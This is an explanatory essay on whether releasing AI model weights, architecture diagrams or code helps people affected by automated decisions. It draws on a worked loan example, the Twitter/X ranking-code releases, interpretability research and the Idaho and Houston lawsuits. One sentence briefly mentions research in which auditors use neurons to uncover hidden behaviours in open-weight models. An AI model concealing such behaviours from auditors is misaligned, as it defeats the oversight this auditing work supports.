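# Whether releasing model weights or architecture diagrams helps affected people understand AI decisions

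## The question, the people affected and the terms

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people. Campaigners and legislators have often demanded that these organisations publish the technical details of their systems. Technical disclosure here means publishing a model's weights, code, architecture or formulas, regardless of who can read them. Researchers have doubted for roughly a decade whether it helps the people affected understand what happened to them.

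In an invented example, a loan applicant has an income of 32,000 and one past debt collection. The lender's automated system, which uses a formula to turn such facts into a score, refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone about whom an AI system makes or shapes a decision, whether or not that person ever uses the system. This applicant only filled in a form and never used the system.

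### What the lender could hand over

The lender could publish the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A simple scoring model may have a handful, and a large language model has billions. The lender could also publish the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's computing parts. Engineers often draw it as a diagram of boxes and arrows, without the learned numbers. Together, the weights and architecture determine how inputs become outputs. Other options are the source code, which is the instructions programmers wrote to train and run the model, and a model card, a structured document in which the developer describes the model's intended uses, test results and limits.

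The lender could also write the applicant a letter about the one decision. The letter might name the debt collection as the main reason. It might give a counterfactual explanation, which is a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision ("without the collection, we would have approved the loan"). It might give a feature attribution, which is a number for each input showing how far that input moved the score from a chosen baseline.

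The weights, architecture diagram, code and model card describe the system used for all applicants. Only the lender's letter is about this applicant and counts as an explanation, which here means an account that someone gives a particular person to answer that person's question about a decision. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and a letter can be clear and polite without being faithful.

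The word "transparency" blurs these distinctions. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act uses it broadly, to cover technical documentation, a system's capabilities and the information that helps an organisation interpret the system's output. A lender that had published its weights could fairly call itself transparent even if an applicant rightly complained of having learned nothing.

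### Who is asking

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom, and used a loan application as one of its test cases. The developer, who works for the lender or a software firm, wants to know where the model performs badly and how to improve it. The professional user is the employee who enters the applicant's data and passes on the result. This employee needs to know whether the data was right and what to tell the customer, but more senior staff have usually set the policy that turns a score into a refusal. An auditor, for example from the financial regulator, asks whether the lender complies with the law across all its cases. The auditor may also want to rerun this applicant's case with altered data. The system must then respond as it did on the day of the decision, which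 can be expensive to ensure if the model keeps changing.

Chatbot users are a newer audience. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists them among the end users who need explanations, alongside professionals in healthcare and autonomous driving. They are easy to confuse with affected people, because one person can be both. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) includes a scenario about Jane, a 67-year-old retiree whose bank refuses her a loan to renovate her home. The bank's system cites her credit score and financial history. Jane wonders whether her age or retirement played a part, and asks a chatbot on the bank's website. If the chatbot and the scoring system run on different models, as they well may, Jane has a question about each. As a chatbot user, she wants to know whether its answer is true, and she can rephrase and ask again. She is also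 an affected person who wants to know about a decision that the chatbot did not make. If the bank published the chatbot's weights, she would still not have the weights of the model used in that decision.

The applicant's "why?" is more than one question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates asking why an outcome differs from the one a person hoped for and asking what would have to change to get a different one. The applicant might want to know whether the debt collection was to blame, or might mainly want to know what income would be enough. The second question is about recourse, which means changing one's own situation to get a better decision next time.

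Asking "why?" also raises a moral question. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people who ask why they were refused a credit card want a justification in terms of reasons, and not just a cause. Suppose the lender proves that a debt collection caused the refusal. The applicant may reply that somebody else ran up the bill, or that one old debt is a poor reason to refuse anyone credit. This reply is an example of contestation, which means arguing that a decision already made was wrong and that the lender should revoke it. Other applicants will want to know whether the system discriminates. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gives discrimination as a typical concern of affected people, whereas an organisation deploying the system might ask whether it cuts costs.

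These interests can conflict, so one document will rarely suit everybody. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality that regulators and auditors require can get in the way of the simplicity that end users look for.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people outside the field ask about AI systems. They interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and from an apartment complex that houses mainly retirees. Each participant had to decide whether to adopt one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's employment prospects or a health wristband for geriatric care. Participants asked whatever they liked for fifteen minutes, then spent another fifteen with a list of questions that earlier researchers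 had collected from people with technical knowledge. The researchers counted 187 questions about the system's specifications, 89 about its use, 69 about its context (what it is for, who is responsible, whether deploying it is right) and 43 about data.

Many of the specification questions, and most of those about data, came only after the participants had seen the list, so those totals are weaker evidence of an appetite for technical detail than they first appear. Without prompting, participants did ask which personal features the employment algorithm considers and how it weighs them, so lay people do have some technical curiosity. Only six questions concerned how the system would handle a particular case. Refused applicants would probably ask more questions of this kind, since the participants were voting on a system and had not yet been turned down for anything.

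Developers have mostly built explanation tools for themselves. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists used these tools to check models before launch, and seldom to explain anything to the people affected. For Mozilla's *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023), Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed or interviewed 59 builders and similarly found that they focused on accuracy and debugging. The sample is small, and only 19 people finished the whole survey. But all of the respondents worked on transparency in their organisations, so one would expect them to pay more attention to affected people than their colleagues do.

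### The argument for release

European law gives technical disclosure real weight. Under *Recital 102* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model with a free and open-source licence counts as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness" if its weights, the information on its architecture and the information on its usage are public. *Recital 104*, on the European Commission's AI Act pages, goes on to excuse the providers of such models from some transparency requirements, unless the model presents a systemic risk. Neither passage is about credit scoring, and the benefits that Recital 102 lists are research, innovation and economic growth. To get from there to the refused applicant takes a longer argument, with four premises:

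1. What the lender releases settles how the decision came about.
2. The affected person can read it.
3. Reading it gives that person an understanding of their own decision.
4. This understanding gives the person warranted trust, or the means to act.

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a system, and tested understanding is how well they predict what it will do, find its errors or answer factual questions about it. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or its operator, and it is warranted when it rises and falls with how well the system works. The means to act are recourse and contestation.

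Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold. If an employee overrode the score by hand, the full weights do not show how the refusal came about, even to an applicant who builds such models for a living. If the weights do show it, an applicant who cannot read them is no closer to understanding the refusal. Another applicant might follow every line and understand how the model works in general without understanding this refusal at all. And someone who understands the refusal perfectly may have nobody to take it to. Evidence against one premise therefore does not refute the other three, and a remedy for one, such as a plainer document, may do nothing for the rest.

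In a weaker version of the argument, an intermediary reads the release instead of the applicant. An intermediary is an auditor, journalist, lawyer or advocate who examines a system on behalf of others. The applicant no longer needs to be able to read the material, but this version assumes that somebody competent will examine it and that the findings will reach the applicant in a usable form.

### The demand for openness and the early doubts

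People wanted to see inside powerful institutions long before computing. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) traces this wish from a Swedish law of 1766, which gave publishers access to government records, to the American Freedom of Information Act two centuries later. By the mid-2010s, scholars were applying the same ideal to algorithms, most prominently Frank Pasquale in *The Black Box Society* (2015).

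Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state deliberately hides its system. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. The third is scale. A machine-learning model may combine so many inputs and learned numbers that its workings do not match the way people reason, and even specialists can fail to understand them. Publication addresses secrecy, but the applicant may still be unable to read what the lender publishes, or may read it without understanding it.

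Müller later classified opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. It is "shallow" when only the person judged does not know, "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when even the experts could not find out. Shallow opacity matters in the loan case, where the lender has the reasons, or could get them, but does not pass them on. The lender could fix this by explaining the reasons in a letter, without releasing any weights.

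*Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd's (2016) prepared remarks for a roundtable in the European Parliament, also warned politicians that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and hides the politics that are really at stake. The following year, New York City came close to requiring such transparency by law. The original bill, quoted in the NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, covered city agencies that use algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would have had to publish their source code and let members of the public submit data and see the system's output.

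At the October 2017 hearing, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich praised the bill's ambition but explained why it would fall short (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before the New York City Council*). The same algorithm can behave quite differently after training on different data, so code without data does not reveal what a predictive system will do. Self-testing is also limited, because a person who enters her details and gets back a score of 42 does not learn why she got it, how she compares with others or how she might improve it. Stoyanovich wanted a right to request further explanation or correction, and an auditor with more access than the general public.

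City officials objected on other grounds. They raised security concerns and told the council that code is "such a small part of decision-making", as the Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) reports. Tech:NYC, a group that represents technology companies, called the bill unworkable because it could force firms to publish confidential information. The officials' remark directly challenges the premise that the released material is enough to show how a decision was made, though an agency has obvious reasons to play down the importance of its code.

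The bill originally included a duty to publish source code, but the council dropped it. The version it passed in December 2017, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), set up a task force instead. Among other things, the task force had to recommend a procedure by which an affected person could "request and receive an explanation" of a decision. A separate clause covered information for the general public, including technical information "where appropriate". The lawmakers thus treated explaining a decision to one person as separate from giving the public information about the system.

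Ananny and Crawford made the most general case against assuming that seeing a system means understanding it. They list ten limits of the transparency ideal. Several concern power, because exposure changes little if those exposed can ignore it, and it leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. An organisation can also hide what matters in a mass of disclosed material. Other limits concern time, since code and training data give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. They propose examining the people, institutions and rules around the model as well as the model itself. For the applicant, that would mean asking who set the threshold for refusal and who may override it.

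They think accountability may sometimes require access to code. But they point to Google's photo application, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. The engineers had complete access to the system's design and still could not pinpoint the fault.

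## What weights and architecture diagrams say about one decision

The argument for release starts from the premise that the published material settles how a decision came about. If the lender's model is simple enough, it does. Suppose the lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores 0 or more:

```
score = -1 + 0.05 × income in thousands - 0.8 × debt collections
```

The applicant has an income of 32,000 and one collection, so the score is -1 + 1.6 - 0.8 = -0.2, and the lender refuses. The three fixed numbers in the formula are the model's weights. An applicant who knew them and the pass mark could redo the sum on paper. The score would have been 0.6 without the collection, or 0, the pass mark, with the collection and an income of 36,000. The applicant could also work out that the lender approves anyone who earns at least 20,000, plus another 16,000 for each collection.

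Even here, a larger weight doesn't always mean a larger effect on the score. The collections weight is sixteen times the income weight, yet income moved this applicant's score by 1.6 and the collection moved it by only 0.8. The size of the income weight depends on the unit, which in this formula is thousands. If the lender counted income in single units, the weight would be 0.00005 and every decision would stay the same.

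### The same lender with a small network

Now suppose that the lender switches to a neural network. In a network, the inputs first pass through intermediate units, which engineers call neurons. Each neuron does a small calculation, and a final step combines the results. This network has two neurons, h1 and h2:

```
h1 = max(0, 0.05 × income in thousands - 1)
h2 = debt collections
score = h1 - 0.8 × h2
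```

The "max" sets h1 to 0 whenever the calculation inside the brackets is negative. For the applicant, h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 1, so the score is again -0.2.

The network gives the same score as the formula to everyone who earns 20,000 or more, but the scores can differ for people who earn less. For somebody who earns 10,000 and has no collections, the formula gives -0.5 and the lender refuses. In the network, h1 and the score are both 0 for that person, and the lender approves. With this network, the lender approves even a person with no income, as long as that person has no collections. Few readers would notice this from the weights without trying some cases.

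The lender can also change the weights without changing any decision. Multiply both numbers inside h1 by 10, and multiply h1 by 0.1 in the last step to make up for it:

```
h1 = max(0, 0.5 × income in thousands - 10)
h2 = debt collections
score = 0.1 × h1 - 0.8 × h2
```

Now h1 is 6 for the applicant, it contributes 0.6 to the score, and the total is still -0.2. The score is also unchanged for every other possible applicant, because max(0, 10z) always equals 10 × max(0, z). Any positive number would work in place of 10, so infinitely many sets of weights make identical decisions. The lender could also list the neurons in a different order. Two neurons have two possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

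A single weight in a network has no meaning apart from all the others that act on the same signal. For example, one lender's model might multiply income by 0.05, while another's multiplies it by 0.5 and later multiplies the result by 0.1. Income has the same effect in both models, but somebody who compared only the 0.05 and the 0.5 might conclude that the second lender gives income ten times as much importance.

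### What the diagram leaves open

If the weight of -0.8 in the first version of the network were -0.5 instead, the applicant's h1 would still be 0.6, the score would be 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1, and the lender would approve the loan. The architecture diagram would be the same, with two inputs, two neurons and one output. It would also be the same if the weight were +0.8 and the lender rewarded people for having debts.

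An architecture diagram shows which numbers the model combines, but not how much each input counts or whether it counts for or against a loan applicant. A model that refuses the loan and one that grants it can have the same diagram, so an applicant who has only the diagram cannot tell them apart.

If the lender labels the diagram's inputs honestly, Jane, the retiree who wondered whether her age had counted against her, could check whether age is among them. She would still have to consider whether another input, such as pension income, stands in for it. But the lender could give her the same information by listing the inputs in a sentence. A diagram of a large language model mostly lacks even this benefit, because the input is whatever text somebody enters, and most of these models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, so their diagrams look much alike.

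A large model's size also makes its weights harder to use. Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has roughly 32 billion weights. Reading one every second without stopping would take a person about a thousand years. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but do not understand why those operations result in the behaviour they see.

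Anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough computing power can run a loan application through the model and see the result, and specialists can learn a good deal by varying the input. But rerunning a refused application only confirms the refusal, and it requires the exact input and everything else the lender used with the model.

### What a release usually omits

A loan decision involves more than a model turning inputs into an output. Someone collects the applicant's data, software converts it into the model's inputs, the lender sets a pass mark, and staff may have their own rules. Published weights usually come without most of this. The examples below all use the same weights as the original formula.

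| What the release omits | What might have happened | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's data | A credit bureau put somebody else's debt in the file | The lender refuses at -0.2, but the correct score is 0.6 |
| Preprocessing (how software prepares the inputs) | "Income" means take-home pay, which is 26,000 | The lender refuses at -0.5 |
| The threshold | The lender approves at -0.3 or above | The lender approves at -0.2 |
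| Human policy | Staff refuse anyone in the first year of a job | The lender refuses whatever the score |

In the preprocessing example, the published formula could harm an applicant who took it to mean income before tax. They might work towards a salary of 36,000, apply again, and be surprised by a second refusal, because their take-home pay would still fall well short.

Releases also often omit the training data. The weights show that a collection subtracts 0.8 points, but not why it subtracts 0.8 rather than 0.5. Earlier customers with collections may have often failed to repay, or the lender may have trained the model on the decisions of loan officers who disliked such customers. An applicant who wants to argue that the rule is unfair would need to know which.

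If the lender used a language model to assess applications, the model would also receive a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, with each case. Adding "treat any debt collection as serious" to the prompt could change many decisions without changing any weights. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, a policy primer about digital platforms, calls raw information "not interpretable" without a clear understanding of the internal policies behind an algorithm or access to its training data. That claim is too strong for a three-number formula, but it fits the larger systems that companies have opened up.

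### Twitter, X and Parcoursup

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published code for the algorithm that selects and orders the posts each user sees. The algorithm also affects people who post, because it shapes how many others see what they write. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The code relied on models that had learned how to rank posts from data about users' behavior. Twitter withheld both the models and the data, which it could not release without violating users' privacy. So nobody could use the code to find out why the platform had or had not recommended a particular post to a particular user. Twitter suggested that people train the models on simulated data, which would give engineers useful practice but produce different models from the ones Twitter was running.

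Narayanan thought the most important thing Twitter revealed was its formula for ranking posts. For each post, the models estimate the probability that a user will like it, reply to it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, adds up the results, and places posts with higher totals higher in the feed. Twitter adjusted the formula often and stored it outside the code, so it had to publish the formula separately. It had already updated the public version once by the time Narayanan wrote.

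The formula was of some use to ordinary people. It weighted negative feedback heavily, so users could learn that marking posts as "not interested" would improve their feeds. They could also see from the code that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. How many more readers this brought depended on the user and the post, and only Twitter could have measured it.

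Twitter, by then renamed X, published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026. According to documentation quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics (rules of thumb written by programmers). A transformer based on Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, now estimated how each user would react to each post. This moved more of the ranking out of readable code and into learned weights.

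In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code a "redacted" version of the algorithm and said that nobody could really use it for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". X had also withheld the fixed numbers in the formula, citing security, though Twitter had published them in 2023. Users still posted long threads of advice based on the code, including one with more than 350,000 views that told people X would reward those who "conversate". Thickstun said that users could not possibly draw such conclusions from what X had released.

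X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July to publish the entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The check matters because publishing code does not prove that a company runs it.

A much fuller release followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes it as containing the ranking formula's real numbers, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the code X uses to train and run its model. Antipov mentions synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for people who want to experiment, but no trained weights. (Press reports often call the numbers in the formula "weights". They are settings that multiply the model's predictions, and are different from the numbers the model learned.)

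The release addressed one of the researchers' main complaints, but readers soon misunderstood it. The formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report for abuse a weight of -234. Dividing one by the other, people concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The next day X added a note explaining that the formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports. The probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

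Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, a thousandth of that. The like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117, a little under half as much. The numbers X published were genuine and people copied them correctly, but they thought the numbers multiplied something other than probabilities.

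The August release helps authors in a general way. The filter code shows, for example, that a post with certain spam labels can stay visible to the author's followers while the platform stops recommending it to strangers. Antipov points out that this would explain why some authors still get reactions from their regular readers when new views suddenly drop. But an author cannot tell from the code whether X has put such a label on a particular post.

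X launched a separate tool called Under the Hood. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. Antipov adds that the tool began as a pilot for a random group of accounts, and that the file contains summary statistics on the labels applied over the past month. The file is in JSON, a format meant mainly for software, so it isn't easy to read, but unlike published code, it describes one person's account.

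The disclosure for Parcoursup, France's national platform for admission to higher education, had a different gap. In 2018 the French government published the code for the national stage, which turns universities' rankings of applicants into offers. The universities' local criteria for ranking applicants stayed unpublished. An applicant ranked 900th for a course with 200 places could study the national code and confirm that this rank led to no offer. But the applicant presumably wanted to know why the university had ranked them 900th, which the code doesn't show because it takes the rank as an input. In the loan example, this would be like publishing the rule "approve at 0 or above" and keeping the scoring formula secret.

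### How far specialists can read weights

None of these releases included the trained weights of a large model, so they do not show what a complete release would achieve. But companies have published the weights of many language models, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of these models do.

Much of the recent work concerns neurons. In the small loan network, the neuron h1 measures how far an income exceeds 20,000. Researchers would like to describe the neurons of large models as simply. A few years ago many considered this hopeless, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers instead trained a second model to separate the apparent mixtures, and studied that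 second model.

That view has shifted a good deal in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's behavior can be explained with about as few of its own neurons as features from one popular kind of second model. They used this to trace which neurons contribute to a model's outputs.

The boldest claim came in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as a single thing. Even so, the share of poles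 understood is far higher than the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found interpretable in 2023.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, a group including Cammarata, then tested how well descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They gave a judge model a description of a neuron and asked it whether that neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. They also found that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

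Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme reached compatible results by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is activated by both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. They also found that a model's knowledge of a single fact is spread out, since they usually had to alter many neurons before the model answered wrongly. Most of those neurons stood for something connected with the fact, so a specialist could still interpret it.

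The number of neurons involved makes a single decision very hard to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The largest needed about 286,000, although this was a smaller share of its neurons (21.5% against 37.9%). These figures probably overstate the length of an explanation, since many of those neurons may do routine work such as grammar, and tracing methods like that of Arora and colleagues aim to find the ones that matter for a particular output. But even if only one in a thousand mattered, an explanation of the largest model's output would include about 286 neurons per token.

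Even a perfect label for every neuron would not be enough. In the loan network, the labels "income above 20,000" and "number of collections" are equally accurate whether the last weight is -0.5 and the lender approves or it is -0.8 and the lender refuses. Explaining the decision also requires the weights and this applicant's data. With two neurons, combining these takes only quick arithmetic. With many thousands, a specialist would have to trace the neurons' combined effect, decide which part of it answers the applicant's question, and put the result into words the applicant can use. The studies above mostly concern what neurons do in general, and none was designed to explain a decision to the person it affected.

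Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs interpretability now, and neither change shows that reading weights has failed. But the changes suggest that refused applicants should not expect these teams to build tools for them soon. Auditors have more to gain, because Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with published weights.

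### Simple models as an exception

Simple models are an exception to the doubts above. Lenders do not need 32 billion weights to score a loan. If a lender uses the three-number formula, publishing it lets every applicant check the lender's arithmetic, see exactly what would have been enough for approval, and compare their treatment with anyone else's. A letter about one refusal would not show all that. This is one reason some researchers want high-stakes decisions to rely only on simple models.

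This exception holds only if the lender also publishes the pass mark, says what counts as "income" and as a "collection", shows the applicant the data it used, and bases its decision on the score. The model must also be simple all the way from the facts to the decision. X's ranking formula, like the loan formula, multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. But its inputs are the predictions of a large network, so a user who knows the formula still cannot calculate the score of a single post. A lender could do the same thing by adding a term such as "0.3 × predicted reliability" to its formula and using a neural network to predict the reliability. The published formula would look almost as simple as before, but the applicant could no longer work out the score.

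## What experts can do with a released model for the people affected

Defenders of release can argue that it could help a refused loan applicant who will never read the lender's weights, because an intermediary could examine what was released and find a fault the applicant would have missed. Similarly, few citizens read their government's accounts, but ministers know that journalists and opposition politicians do.

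An expert who has the bank's model can also check whether it treats older people worse, which Jane, the retiree, cannot tell from her own refusal or from any letter explaining it. The expert can run thousands of applications through the model, change only the age in each, and count how many decisions change, without having to take the bank's word for the result.

For a release to help the applicant in this way, five things have to happen, and each can go wrong:

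1. **Access.** An intermediary gets what the lender actually used. The lender may withhold the data or the pass mark, or publish one model and run another.
2. **Examination.** Somebody competent studies it. There may be nobody with the time, money or interest.
3. **Finding.** The study establishes something definite. Experts may disagree, or the material may be too thin.
4. **Channel.** A court, regulator or newspaper takes up the finding. A court may decide that a crude system is still lawful.
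5. **Remedy.** The affected people get something out of it. The lender may improve the model for future applicants and let old refusals stand.

Publishing a model helps experts get access to it but does little to help with the rest of their work. Access to a formula mattered a great deal in two American lawsuits, one over disability benefits and one over teachers' jobs.

### Idaho's disability budgets

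Idaho uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. Each year an assessor records what help a participant needs with things like eating and dressing. A spreadsheet then turns the answers into a budget, which caps what the state will pay for their care. The calculation is about as simple as the three-number loan formula. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), it began with a fixed sum and adjusted it. For a participant called K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs.

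Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, told a US Senate committee that some participants' budgets had suddenly fallen. Matthew S.'s budget went from $52,000 to $34,000 without explanation. Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the new figures, and the state's lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret. Thirteen participants sued in 2012. Within weeks, the court ordered the state to disclose the system, which turned out to be formulas in the hidden cells of a fairly basic Excel file.

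The formulas did not explain the cuts. Officials testified that the budgets had dropped after the department re-ran its statistical model and revised the formulas, but none could say why some people had lost so much, and each referred the lawyers to a colleague. The participants' side had to hire a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid money and an expert on developmental disability. These experts cost more than $40,000, and the lawyers and paralegals worked over 2,000 hours.

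Much of the damaging evidence concerned the data behind the formulas, and some of it came from the department's own analyst, whom the participants' lawyers questioned under oath. The department had started with the records of 3,512 participants and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had missing information or identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, and even those were doubtful. The department estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for up to 15% of participants, but it had never checked how many actually had inadequate budgets. Nobody could have found these problems in the spreadsheet, because a calculated number doesn't show how many records went into it or whether they were accurate.

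In March 2016 the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. This violated their constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to treat people fairly before taking something away from them.

The participants learned much less about their own budgets than their experts learned about the tool. The state's notices came with copies of the person's assessment and budget calculation, but the court still found that they did not explain the reductions. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes an earlier opinion in which the judge wrote that a notice gave "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" a budget. A calculation shows how this year's figures add up, but not why the total is lower than last year's. The assessor could have thought the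 participant had become better at dressing, or the department could have changed the formula.

The two sides had already agreed that anyone could inspect and copy the state's budget-setting methods. A few points in an assessor's scoring could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars, so the court also told the state to let participants use the booklet in which they had been scored. The booklet's publisher had objected on copyright grounds, and the state had kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that participants can copy all of their own scoring under the later settlement.

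Even with the booklet, few participants could have managed an appeal alone. A service coordinator, who helped participants arrange their care, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. The court ordered the state to find a competent person to help each participant before confirming any cut, so that no one would have to appeal alone.

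The remedy is still incomplete. Participants won back their earlier, higher budgets while the case continued, and the state promised in the settlement to build a new tool. It chose a replacement whose publisher refused to give participants the manual, although Eppink says the publisher sold it online for $130. The court ruled for the participants, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. Nearly three years after the deadline for the new tool, the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). In January 2026, the department was back at "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

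### Houston's teacher scores

Teachers in Houston won a lawsuit over their ratings largely because experts never got full access to the scoring method. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated teachers partly on "value-added" scores, which compare the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated them and kept its method secret, even from the district. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

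According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district neither audited the teachers' scores nor paid anyone else to do so. It admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but also failed to reproduce the scores.

SAS's scores were especially hard to check because each one depended on other teachers' results. A teacher would have needed everyone's data to verify a single score. When somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. That would have meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed all the other scores. A lender that approved only the best-scoring half of its applicants would create a similar problem. The applicant's score of -0.2 might pass one month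 and fail the next, and the lender could not prove that either decision was correct without revealing other people's finances.

The court compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. The controllers' urine samples no longer existed, so nobody could retest them, and an appeal court had overturned the dismissals. In May 2017 the Houston court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead, but it did not order SAS to reveal anything. When a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the court wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

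The teachers lost their other claims, in which they argued that the scores were volatile and biased against some kinds of classroom. The court said the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as these have some rational connection to a legitimate goal. Even if an expert with the complete model had proved that it was crude, the teachers might still have lost on this point.

The case was settled in 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice stopped the district from using value-added scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards. The teachers had successfully contested the use of the scores without understanding them. The court had not found an error in any particular teacher's score, and teachers could not learn from its ruling how SAS had calculated theirs.

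Both cases involved public bodies, which the US Constitution requires to provide due process. A customer of a private lender would have to rely on other laws.

### Weights, queries and documents

The Idaho experts needed the department's records and testimony as well as its formulas. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman made a similar point about public algorithms in general in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs used in areas such as policing and child protection. Most replies contained too little to judge the programs by. Some agencies had never created the relevant records, and others cited their contractors' confidentiality claims. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that the public usually needs source code less than it needs to know what a program predicts, what data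 went into it, how it was tested and how officials use the result.

An auditor might also get query access, which is permission to send cases to the lender's running system and see what it decides. The auditor can then answer one of the applicant's questions without seeing any weights. Suppose the auditor leaves the debt collection in the application and tries different incomes, and the system refuses at 34,000 and 35,000 but approves at 36,000. After these three queries, the auditor knows that the applicant needed an income between 35,000 and 36,000. A model with hundreds of inputs would take many more queries, and the lender could limit their number or give auditors a system that makes better decisions than the one it uses on customers.

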